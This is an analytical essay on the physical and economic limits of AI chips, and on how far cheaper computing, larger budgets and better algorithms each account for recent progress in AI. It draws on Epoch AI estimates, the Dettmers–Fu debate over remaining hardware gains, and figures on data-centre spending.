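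Nvidia's next chip, Rubin Ultra, may have less memory than planned, and the memory may also be slower. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, attributes the tests to the shortage of high-bandwidth memory and says that customers may have to rethink how many GPUs a large model needs. Nvidia originally planned a terabyte for each Rubin Ultra, but some designs have as little as 192 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Rubin has 288 gigabytes. The cut is due to a supply shortage rather than a physical limit, so new memory factories could reverse it.

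### Two forecasts of the ceiling

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast when GPUs would stop getting faster. They based their model on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores, the units that calculate in parallel, explained almost all progress in speed. They projected both trends forward until each reached a limit.

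Transistors can't shrink forever, because electrons tunnel through barriers only a few atoms thick and thermal noise can disturb very small switches. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed a hard limit of 0.7 nanometres and thought shrinking would most likely end below 3 nanometres. After that, designers could still add cores by building each from fewer transistors. The lowest count in their data was 600,000 transistors per core, while GPUs for machine learning used about 2.4 million. They sampled different limits and trends 1,000 times, and the median dates were 2030 for the end of shrinking and 2033 for the end of growth in cores. GPUs would reach their maximum performance between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 32-bit arithmetic, not counting matrix units.

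By that measure, Rubin is already within the range. Nvidia lists it at 130 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴. Each of its two dies performs about 65 trillion, slightly fewer than the 67 trillion of the single die in the H100, from 2022. Nvidia used Rubin's extra transistors for other circuits, and the chip is about 270 times as fast in 4-bit matrix arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The forecast may therefore prove accurate for 32-bit speed but be of little use in predicting when AI chips will stop improving.

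The forecast also includes a price-performance figure that appears to be wrong. It puts the fastest possible GPUs at 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar over three years, but a chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second performs only about 10²² operations in that time. If the chip cost $10,000, the range would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar, close to what buyers already get.

Other forecasts allow for more improvement. The model leaves out chips with circuits stacked in several layers, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that transistor density could rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works. *The pace of progress 4 years later* also argues that supposed physical limits often greatly understate how much smaller and denser devices could become. But stacking makes the heat problem worse, because the inner layers are harder to cool. A 2022 industry roadmap projected that the main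 circuit dimensions would stop shrinking around 2028.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu asked a different question in 2023: how many operations could a chip of the present type perform for each joule of energy? They considered 4-bit arithmetic and started with the cost of flipping one transistor. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for erasing a bit at a given temperature, and a reliable switch needs perhaps ten to a hundred times that minimum. They allowed 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per flip. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch in a typical operation, and control circuits could raise that to 3,000. The calculation for switching alone is then:

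operations per joule = 1 ÷ (energy per flip × flips per operation)

The result ranges from 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁸, with a midpoint of 1.9 × 10¹⁶. Charging the wires between transistors also uses energy, and their capacitance per centimetre has barely changed in a decade or two. After including wires and leakage, Ho and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. They excluded reversible computing, which would recover some of the energy otherwise lost as heat but would require very different chips.

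At 1.8 kilowatts, Rubin performs about 1.9 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, some 240 times below the ceiling. The H100 had no 4-bit arithmetic, so comparing the two requires an estimate of its 4-bit efficiency. If its 16-bit efficiency is scaled up sixteenfold, the full theoretical saving from numbers a quarter as long, the H100 is about 200 times below the ceiling. By this estimate the gap has not shrunk since 2023, but the estimate relies on a much larger gain from shorter numbers than Rubin has achieved in practice.

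In 16-bit arithmetic, operations per joule rose only about 1.6-fold in the roughly four years from the H100 to Rubin. At the earlier pace of doubling every 2.7 years, they would have risen 2.8-fold. Even at that earlier pace, energy efficiency would take another 21 years to reach its physical limit. A slowdown this far from the limit suggests that engineering difficulties will matter sooner than thermodynamics.

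### Dettmers and Fu on what remains

In December 2025, two researchers who specialise in making neural networks efficient disagreed about how much progress was left. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that GPUs had reached their best performance per cost around 2018. After that, he wrote, manufacturers added features that could each improve performance only once: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, a unit for moving data, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

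He thinks number formats can't be improved much further, because his research on precision found which formats work best and manufacturers have adopted them. Any further change would improve either memory use or speed while worsening the other. In his view, more efficient arithmetic wouldn't help much either, since moving data is the harder problem and memory already takes up almost all of a chip's area. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, leaving only faster memory and better packaging as sources of further gains.

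The date of 2018 is too early. The H100 performs twice as many 16-bit operations per transistor as the V100 of 2017, and the GB200 gives 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar at the same precision. Dettmers was also wrong that the last significant generation had arrived. Compared with the GB200, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic and 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit, and its memory is 2.4 times as fast.

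But the way Nvidia achieved those gains with Rubin supports much of his argument. Rubin's 16-bit speed rose by the same factor as its number of transistors, and it has no number format shorter than Blackwell's. Much of its extra 8-bit and 4-bit speed came from giving more of the chip to circuits for short numbers, which Nvidia can do only until those circuits fill the available space.

Rubin's price also matters, but Nvidia has not published it. At 4 bits, Rubin is 2.3 times as fast as the GB300, which came out roughly 18 months earlier. To keep performance per dollar growing at Epoch AI's trend of 49 percent a year, Rubin could cost at most about 28 percent more than the GB300. For 16-bit training, Rubin would deliver less performance per dollar than the GB200 if it cost over 60 percent more.

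It is too early to judge Dettmers's forecast about racks. Nvidia projects that training a very large model will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GB200s, but the chip's own 3.5-fold gain accounts for most of that. Nvidia also claims that running one particular model will cost a tenth as much per token. That improvement is larger than the increase in any single specification, so if customers achieve it, it will show that software and system design can still contribute a lot. 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that Nvidia similarly claims ten times as many tokens for the same power.

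Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, replied to Dettmers a week later. He also leads the team that writes low-level GPU programs, or kernels, at Together AI, a cloud company that benefits if such programs can still improve a lot. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his argument, leading training runs often achieve only about 20 percent of their chips' top speed, and models in use often achieve less than 10 percent. Better software and 4-bit training could recover some of the unused speed. The models people were using also reflected what older chips could do, because they had not yet been trained on clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

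DeepSeek-V3, one of Fu's examples, shows how much the 20 percent depends on the definition of top speed. The Chinese model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million chip-hours. Each chip therefore averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is 17 percent of its 8-bit top speed but 35 percent of its 16-bit top speed. When a manufacturer adds a faster format, utilisation measured against the new top speed falls even if every program runs as fast as before. Low utilisation may therefore reflect the memory problem that Dettmers describes, and better software cannot use arithmetic circuits if the memory is too slow to supply them with data.

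Training runs could clearly use chips more efficiently. PulseAugur's *AI scaling hinges on efficiency, not just more GPUs, says AMP founder* reports figures from the investor Anjney Midha for the share of chips' peak computing capacity that training uses: 21 percent for GPT-3, 46 percent for Google's PaLM and less than 10 percent for some recent runs. Midha has an interest in the subject because his company aims to distribute computing power more efficiently. PaLM used all its parameters for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction, which reduces arithmetic but requires chips to exchange more data, so developers may not get back to 46 percent without giving up some of that reduction.

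The Rubin chip is twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, which supports Fu's point about 4-bit training. Researchers have trained a model mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, switched to 16-bit at the end, and reached the same loss as training in 16-bit throughout. Using the method for the largest training runs is riskier, because a failure that appears only at that scale could waste hundreds of millions of dollars.

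His argument about newer chips has held up well. According to 박, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month by December 2026. That is about 72,000 GPUs. Running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, the GPUs shipped in one month could repeat the training of Grok 3 in about 46 days. Most models that will make full use of such chips have yet to appear.

If developers doubled utilisation and doubled speed by training in 4-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, they would get four times as much computation from each chip. Hardware improving at 49 percent a year would take about three and a half years to provide the same gain. Fu is right that this slack exists, but developers can use it only once, so it would delay the slowdown Dettmers expects without preventing it.

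### What software can replace

In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues argued that better programs, better algorithms and simpler, more specialised chips can keep making computers faster once transistors stop shrinking. A lot of software was very inefficient because programmers had long neglected speed and relied on the next generation of chips to provide it.

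Their main example multiplies two matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns on the same 18-core computer, using a series of improved programs.

| Program | Running time, seconds | Speedup over the first program |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 47 |
| C, with the work split among cores | 69.8 | 366 |
| With the matrices divided into small blocks | 3.8 | 6,727 |
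| With several numbers handled per instruction | 1.1 | 23,224 |
| With special processor instructions written in by hand | 0.41 | 62,806 |

The first program, written in Python, took about seven hours, and the last took less than half a second. Rewriting the program in C made it 47 times faster, because Python interprets each step as it runs, while C is translated into machine instructions in advance. Dividing the matrices into blocks made it another 18 times faster, because each block fits in the small, fast memory beside a core, so the core can reuse its numbers before fetching more.

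Almost none of this 62,806-fold gain remains for deep learning, because even neural networks written in Python run their matrix multiplications through libraries that already use parallel cores, blocks and special instructions. A training run at 20 percent of the computer's top speed could gain at most fivefold from perfect code. Twofold is more realistic, since even the last program in the example reached only about 40 percent of top speed.

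Software has more room to improve outside the standard matrix multiplications. A new chip needs new kernels before programs can use it fully, and unusual network designs often run on poorly tuned code. Combining several steps into one kernel can also avoid writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back, which helps most when memory access limits speed. Leiserson and colleagues expected such gains to be uneven and have diminishing returns, unlike the regular improvements from shrinking transistors.

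Specialised hardware has diminishing returns, since matrix units have already provided the largest gain from removing general-purpose circuitry. Designers could build chips for narrower tasks, such as running one type of model, but each chip would have fewer buyers to share its development cost and could become useless if researchers switched to a different type of network.

Tuning code may become cheaper. Scarce specialists used to need weeks or months to write a fast kernel, but Fu reports that AI models can now write them with human guidance. That makes tuning worthwhile for programs with too few users to justify a specialist's time, including many research programs, but it does not raise a chip's top speed.

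## How much of past progress came from cheaper chips

Cheaper chips account for roughly a quarter of the recent growth in training compute. They account directly for a smaller share of the gains in what models can do, because better methods also contributed. These shares leave out any effect cheaper chips had on how much developers spent or which methods they discovered.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

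A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or using faster ones. Epoch AI measured all three for models released since 2018 that ranked in the top ten by training compute at release. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor, then repeated the calculation on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results varied.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth in training compute |
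|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Length of training | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three factors multiply together, so the shares use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For chip speed, the calculation is:

ln 1.41 ÷ (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) = 27%

Multiplying the growth rates of the three factors gives 3.6-fold growth a year, but training compute grew 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since the chip count may be known for one model and the training time for another. Among models for which all three figures are known, their product grew 4.3-fold a year.

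The shares depend somewhat on the choice of models. Among the top five models, the number of chips accounts for 48 percent of the growth. If the series starts in 2017, chip speed grows 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, probably because Nvidia introduced its matrix units that year. Developers may also have used a growing share of their chips' top speed. In the 22 models with data, that share rose about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for 7 percent of the growth. The sample is too small to give that estimate much weight.

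Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by training time, grew 2.6-fold a year and accounted for almost three-quarters of the growth in training compute.

### Faster chips and cheaper computing

A faster chip does not make computing cheaper if its price rises as much as its speed. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much, so on a log scale, the higher price offset about a third of the gain in speed. Computing can also get cheaper without faster chips, as it did when the price of the H100 fell.

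Price-performance is therefore a better measure than speed of what cheaper computing contributed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, its share of that growth is:

ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5 = 0.40 ÷ 1.61 = 25%

Training compute doubles about 2.3 times a year, and cheaper chips account for a little over half of one of those doublings. At that rate, compute grows 3,125-fold over five years. With the same spending but no improvement in price-performance, it would grow about 430-fold.

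Across the 90 percent interval for price-performance, cheaper chips account for 19 to 31 percent of the growth in training compute. At the slower pace of 2006 to 2021, when price-performance grew about 32 percent a year, they would account for 17 percent. At the central estimate, the rest of the fivefold annual growth is a factor of about 3.4, close to the 3.5-fold annual rise in training costs reported by Epoch AI.

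The 25 percent share for cheaper chips and the 27 percent share for faster ones measure different things, so their closeness doesn't confirm either figure. The first is based on speed per dollar across all AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, including those that companies bought to run models. The second is based on speed per chip and covers only the chips used in the largest training runs since 2018. It also takes time to finish a model on newly bought chips, so some of the improvement in 2025 will appear in later models.

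The 25 percent figure is also right only if budgets would have grown just as fast whatever computing cost. If developers instead buy 2 percent more computing for each 1 percent fall in its price, a 1.49-fold gain in price-performance raises compute 2.2-fold (1.49²), which is half of the fivefold growth on a log scale. If they buy only 0.5 percent more, the share falls to 12 percent.

### Compute and better methods

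Developers also learned to get more out of the same amount of compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They warned that this figure could greatly understate progress, because it covers only the compute needed to reach 2012's level of accuracy. It leaves out the gain at 2019's best accuracy, which might have taken an enormous amount of compute to reach with 2012's methods.

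For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on two kinds of text, Wikipedia articles and a collection called the Penn Treebank. They then adapted the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token of training text counts for more every year:

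L = A / (N × e^(aY))^α + B / (D × e^(bY))^β

L, N and D again stand for loss, parameters and training tokens. Y is the number of years since a starting date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and data. The formula leaves out the minimum loss E because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the model and estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They extrapolated that this requirement fell about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, using a slightly shorter halving time of 7.8 months, the median across their ten best versions. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it contributed 58 percent of the combined growth on a log scale.

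They also calculated Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages how much each factor improves the predicted result over every possible order of adding the factors. By this measure, compute accounts for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement and methods for 5 to 40 percent. Compute's share was larger in later comparisons, rising from 59 percent between a 2012 network and a 2016 one to 87 percent between a 2018 transformer and DeepMind's Gopher from 2021.

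Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a 22,000-fold saving, and they advise caution about extrapolating to one. Better methods and larger models also tended to appear at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate with any statistical model.

### Savings that grow with scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training models with and without particular improvements.

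Researchers removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements had cut compute by less than half. Multiplying the separate savings, including that from the switch to the transformer itself, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but the combined improvements saved only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time raises the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

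Much of the missing saving seems to appear only in larger models. Before the transformer, developers commonly used a network called an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which means a better model.

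They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they assign to a 2023 training run. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed 352-fold. Dividing compute between parameters and data according to DeepMind's recommendation rather than Kaplan and colleagues' cuts it another 3.7-fold, and all the other improvements together cut it 2.6-fold. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose benefits grow with scale, account for 88 percent of it, measured in logarithms.

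Better methods have therefore helped large developers much more than small ones. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold. Hardware performance that doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, improves 32-fold over the same period. Better hardware may therefore have contributed more than better methods for small models.

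The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation and could be far off. Training a 29-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 amount. Researchers also spent years learning to scale transformers well, and similar effort might have improved the LSTM. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer saved only 6.6-fold at nearly the same scale, because they model its effect as a fixed percentage reduction in loss and other progress as a steady yearly trend. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 50, so the size of the transformer's contribution is still very uncertain. But its advantage did grow with scale over the range tested in the experiments.

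Savings that depend on scale also make a yearly rate of algorithmic progress harder to interpret. Suppose developers keep using the same kind of transformer and only make it larger. Its efficiency would appear to improve by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from buying more compute rather than from new discoveries.

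*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of this dependence as a formula:

capability = min(methods, compute) × compute

Under the usual formula, methods × compute, each gets an independent share of the credit for progress. The credit can't be divided this way in the extreme case, where a good method is useless until someone has enough compute to use it. If methods are already ahead of compute in that case, improving them further does nothing, while doubling compute can quadruple capability.

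The same work offers another explanation for why recent methods suit large models. Researchers may have looked for such methods because they expected compute to keep growing. If it had stopped growing, they might have put more effort into improving small models and made more progress there than the historical record suggests.

### Frontier models and efficient small models

A company may also have methods that its competitors lack. To find out how much these matter, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using this equation:

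log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its distance from 100 percent. The period term measures progress that all developers shared. The developer term measures how much better a company's models do than expected from their compute and release date, and the remainder covers differences between individual models.

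Compute explains 32 percent of the differences in scores across all the models, and 45 percent among ten major developers, but Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to it. They compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period of their data, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The score rose from 30 to 85 percent, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. The increase in compute alone predicts a rise of 2.9, while shared progress predicts 0.7 and company methods 0.3. The actual rise was smaller than the total of these predictions because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 was relative to Meta's.

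The frontier comparison relies on an uncertain outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That is about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 used and almost nine times as much as Grok 3. If GPT-4.5 took only as much as Grok 3, the increase since Llama 2 would be about 580-fold, and compute would still predict 2.2 points of the 2.5-point rise under the same equation. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the models whose compute figures came from that source, and compute remained the main factor.

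Llama 2 was also behind the frontier in 2023. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 25 times as much compute. The comparison therefore exaggerates how fast frontier compute grew, but it still shows how strongly scores rise with compute.

Shared progress produced a 7.5-fold saving over the period. Nearly all of it had appeared by the first half of 2024, and the estimate for the following nine months is no higher. The estimates are uncertain enough that some further progress may have occurred, but they give little support to a smooth yearly improvement.

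Better methods had their largest effect on small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Even within one company, a model near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. Some of these gains may reflect compute missing from the data, because a company can train a small model on a larger model's answers, and the small model's total excludes the compute used to train the larger one.

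The study measures how much compute developers used, regardless of what they paid for it. Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 came out about 19 months apart, during which chip price-performance roughly doubled. On a log scale, that doubling is only 8 percent of a 5,000-fold increase in compute, or 11 percent of a 580-fold increase. Larger purchases, longer runs and the difference between the two companies' budgets account for nearly all the rest.

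### Why the price of a given score fell

Cheaper chips also reduce the cost of running a finished model. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and finds that the price of a given capability fell five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper chips, competition and better methods all contributed, and the paper separates their effects. For each test, the researchers multiplied the number of tokens a model used by the cheapest available price per token. They counted tokens because a newer model may cost less per token but need many more of them to reach an answer.

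They then estimated how fast the price fell for models with the same score, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and performance. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can run these and sell access, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Finally, they divided the fall in price by the improvement in hardware, assuming that hardware costs fell 30 percent a year.

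The table shows results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and AIME, a mathematics contest. The competition row shows the overall decline divided by the decline for open-weight models.

| Annual reduction in price | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Part due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
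| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to better methods | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

On a log scale, cheaper hardware accounts for 21 percent of the decline on GPQA-Diamond, and better methods account for 70 percent. On AIME, the shares are 15 and 48 percent. Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 49 percent a year for price-performance would lower the estimate for methods only slightly, to about 3.1-fold on both tests.

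The table makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The 90 percent interval for the effect of methods on GPQA-Diamond runs from 1.5- to 6.8-fold. When the researchers included every open-weight model instead of only the most cost-effective ones, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the data were consistent with no decline. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software, they had only 13 data points in the main sample and too few open-weight models to separate the causes.

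The method also assumes that open-weight and private models improve technically at the same rate. If private developers found better techniques for mathematics, for example, some of the 2.5-fold reduction on AIME that the method attributes to competition would be due to those techniques instead.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the top-scoring model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models grew larger and produced longer chains of reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. Higher spending on running models, as well as on training them, therefore contributed to progress.

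### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, has asked them how much slower progress would have been if computing costs had fallen less. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) stated that hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 20 "over the last n years". It then asked respondents how much less progress in AI capabilities they would have expected if costs had fallen by only a factor of five, "around half as far on a log scale". Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) used almost the same wording but specified ten years.

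The table gives the median answers to this question and to four others about the previous decade.

| Imagined change | Less progress, 2016 survey | Less progress, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

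The 2016 hardware figure comes from only 64 answers. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, 17 percent of those invited, and each saw only some of the questions.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a similar result from a 2023 survey. Respondents again thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, but they considered all five inputs important. The paper takes the fairly even answers as evidence against the common belief that cheap computing is the dominant driver. It also reports suspiciously many answers of 0 and 100 percent, which suggests some people misunderstood the questions.

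The questions may have made hardware seem more important. Raising the final price of hardware fourfold is a bigger change than halving a budget. In the wording published by AI Impacts, the hardware question also included an example answer of 75 percent, for someone who thinks progress is proportional to computing per dollar. The questions about data, funding and algorithms used only 20 percent as an example, so respondents may have started from a higher number for hardware.

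The survey answers are also much larger than the direct effect on compute would suggest. At 4.4-fold a year, training compute grows about 2.7-million-fold in a decade. If computing had cost four times as much at the end of the decade and budgets had stayed the same, the largest models would have had a quarter of the compute, which is only 9 percent less growth on a log scale. The median researcher in 2022 estimated a 60 percent loss of progress. Some may have thought that expensive chips would also have discouraged investment and slowed the discovery of new methods, but they were not asked to separate these effects.

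### Experiments need computing too

Researchers find better methods partly by trying them. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) describes AI research as a search for better algorithms, which cheaper hardware speeds up by letting researchers run more experiments, and a wider range of them, in the same time. A method discovered this way counts as algorithmic progress in every estimate above, even if the researchers could not have afforded the experiments ten years earlier.

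The results on scale make this dependence more important. If a method saves little compute in a small model but a lot in a large one, a researcher with only a few chips may wrongly discard it after testing it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods could even make small models worse and large ones better. A shortage of compute would then delay researchers in discovering such methods as well as in using them.

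*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) favours a production function, an economic model in which computing resources and developers' time combine to produce new AI models. It concludes that Moore's law is the dominant factor in progress, though in a more complicated way than people usually assume. But it uses "Moore's law" to mean the exponential growth of computational resources, so its conclusion does not separate the effect of cheaper chips from that of larger purchases.

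A rough calculation shows how much the link between experiments and methods could matter. Suppose that each year training compute grows fivefold and better methods triple what developers can do with it, for a combined growth of 15-fold. The table divides that growth on a log scale, under different assumptions about how much progress in methods depends on growth in compute. "More spending" includes both larger purchases and longer training.

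| Progress in methods that depends on growing compute | Cheaper chips | More spending | Independent progress in methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45% | 41% |
| Half | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| All | 25% | 75% | 0% |

Even if every new method depended on growing compute, cheaper chips would account for only a quarter of total progress, because increased spending provides the other three-quarters of the growth in compute. Their share would reach half only if cheaper chips also caused much of that spending, as in the example where developers buy 2 percent more computing for every 1 percent fall in price.

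The calculation treats all researchers as if their budgets grew as fast as those for the largest training runs. A university group with a fixed budget can run more experiments only because computing gets cheaper. If such groups discover many of the methods that companies later use at scale, cheaper chips have contributed more to progress in methods than their share of companies' training compute implies.

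## How long spending can keep growing

At the recent pace of fivefold growth a year, the compute used to train the largest language models rises a hundredfold in about 2.9 years. If developers stopped raising their budgets and relied only on chips that improve 49 percent a year per dollar, the same increase would take about 11.5 years. Both figures come from one formula:

years to a hundredfold increase = ln 100 ÷ ln (yearly growth in spending × yearly growth in price-performance)

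The table applies it to several rates of growth in the cost of a training run, with price-performance always rising 1.49-fold a year.

| Growth in spending per year | Growth in training compute per year | Years to a hundredfold increase | Increase in spending by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold, the recent pace | 5-fold | 2.9 | 32-fold |
| Twofold | 3-fold | 4.2 | 19-fold |
| 60 percent | 2.4-fold | 5.3 | 12-fold |
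| 3 percent, like a growing economy | 1.5-fold | 10.8 | 1.4-fold |
| None | 1.49-fold | 11.5 | None |

If spending kept growing at its recent pace, a developer that pays $500 million for a training run today would pay $16 billion for one within three years.

If spending on AI chips stopped rising, growth in the world's AI computing power would slow only gradually, because old chips keep working. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If buyers then held their spending constant and retired no chips, the world's total AI computing power would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, and growth would then slow towards 1.49-fold a year.

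### Budgets so far

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of 41 training runs from late 2015 to 2023, all for models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. The cost of a model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

A developer keeps its chips after a run, so Cottier and colleagues charged each run only for the value its chips lost while it lasted:

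chip cost of a run ≈ value of one chip × chip-hours × 0.32 ÷ 8,760

A $30,000 chip costs about $1.10 an hour. This is its price multiplied by 0.32, a yearly depreciation rate based on how fast new chips improved, and divided by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Chips made up only 44 percent of the average hardware and energy bill, and most of the rest went on servers and networks, so halving the price of chips alone would have cut the bill by about a fifth.

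GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million on this method, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

Cottier and colleagues projected a $1 billion training run by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's newer estimate, that costs grow 3.5-fold a year, implies an earlier date. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues' slower rate gives a cost of about $500 million by early 2026, and Epoch AI's gives about $1.5 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put frontier training costs at hundreds of millions of dollars, which fits the slower rate better, though companies rarely publish what they spend.

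Investment in data centres is easier to follow. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). Five of them now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. By October, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon expected to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

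TrendForce expects capital spending by nine American and Chinese cloud companies to reach $957 billion in 2026, up 106 percent, and to pass $1.5 trillion in 2027, up another 60 percent, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects about $1.6 trillion from eight companies.

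With price-performance rising 49 percent, a 60 percent increase in spending would buy 2.4 times as much computing power as the year before, close to the recent growth rate. But EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the spending increase to more expensive components, and that part buys no extra computing power.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

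The leading developers have expanded faster than the industry that supplies them. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) equates the 2025 figure to the computing power of about 1.7 million H100 chips. After allowing for better chips, it estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s by the end of that year and was likely growing faster than OpenAI.

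Together, the two companies used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute. If they start at 20 percent and keep quadrupling their compute while the world's triples, then after t years:

share of world compute = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

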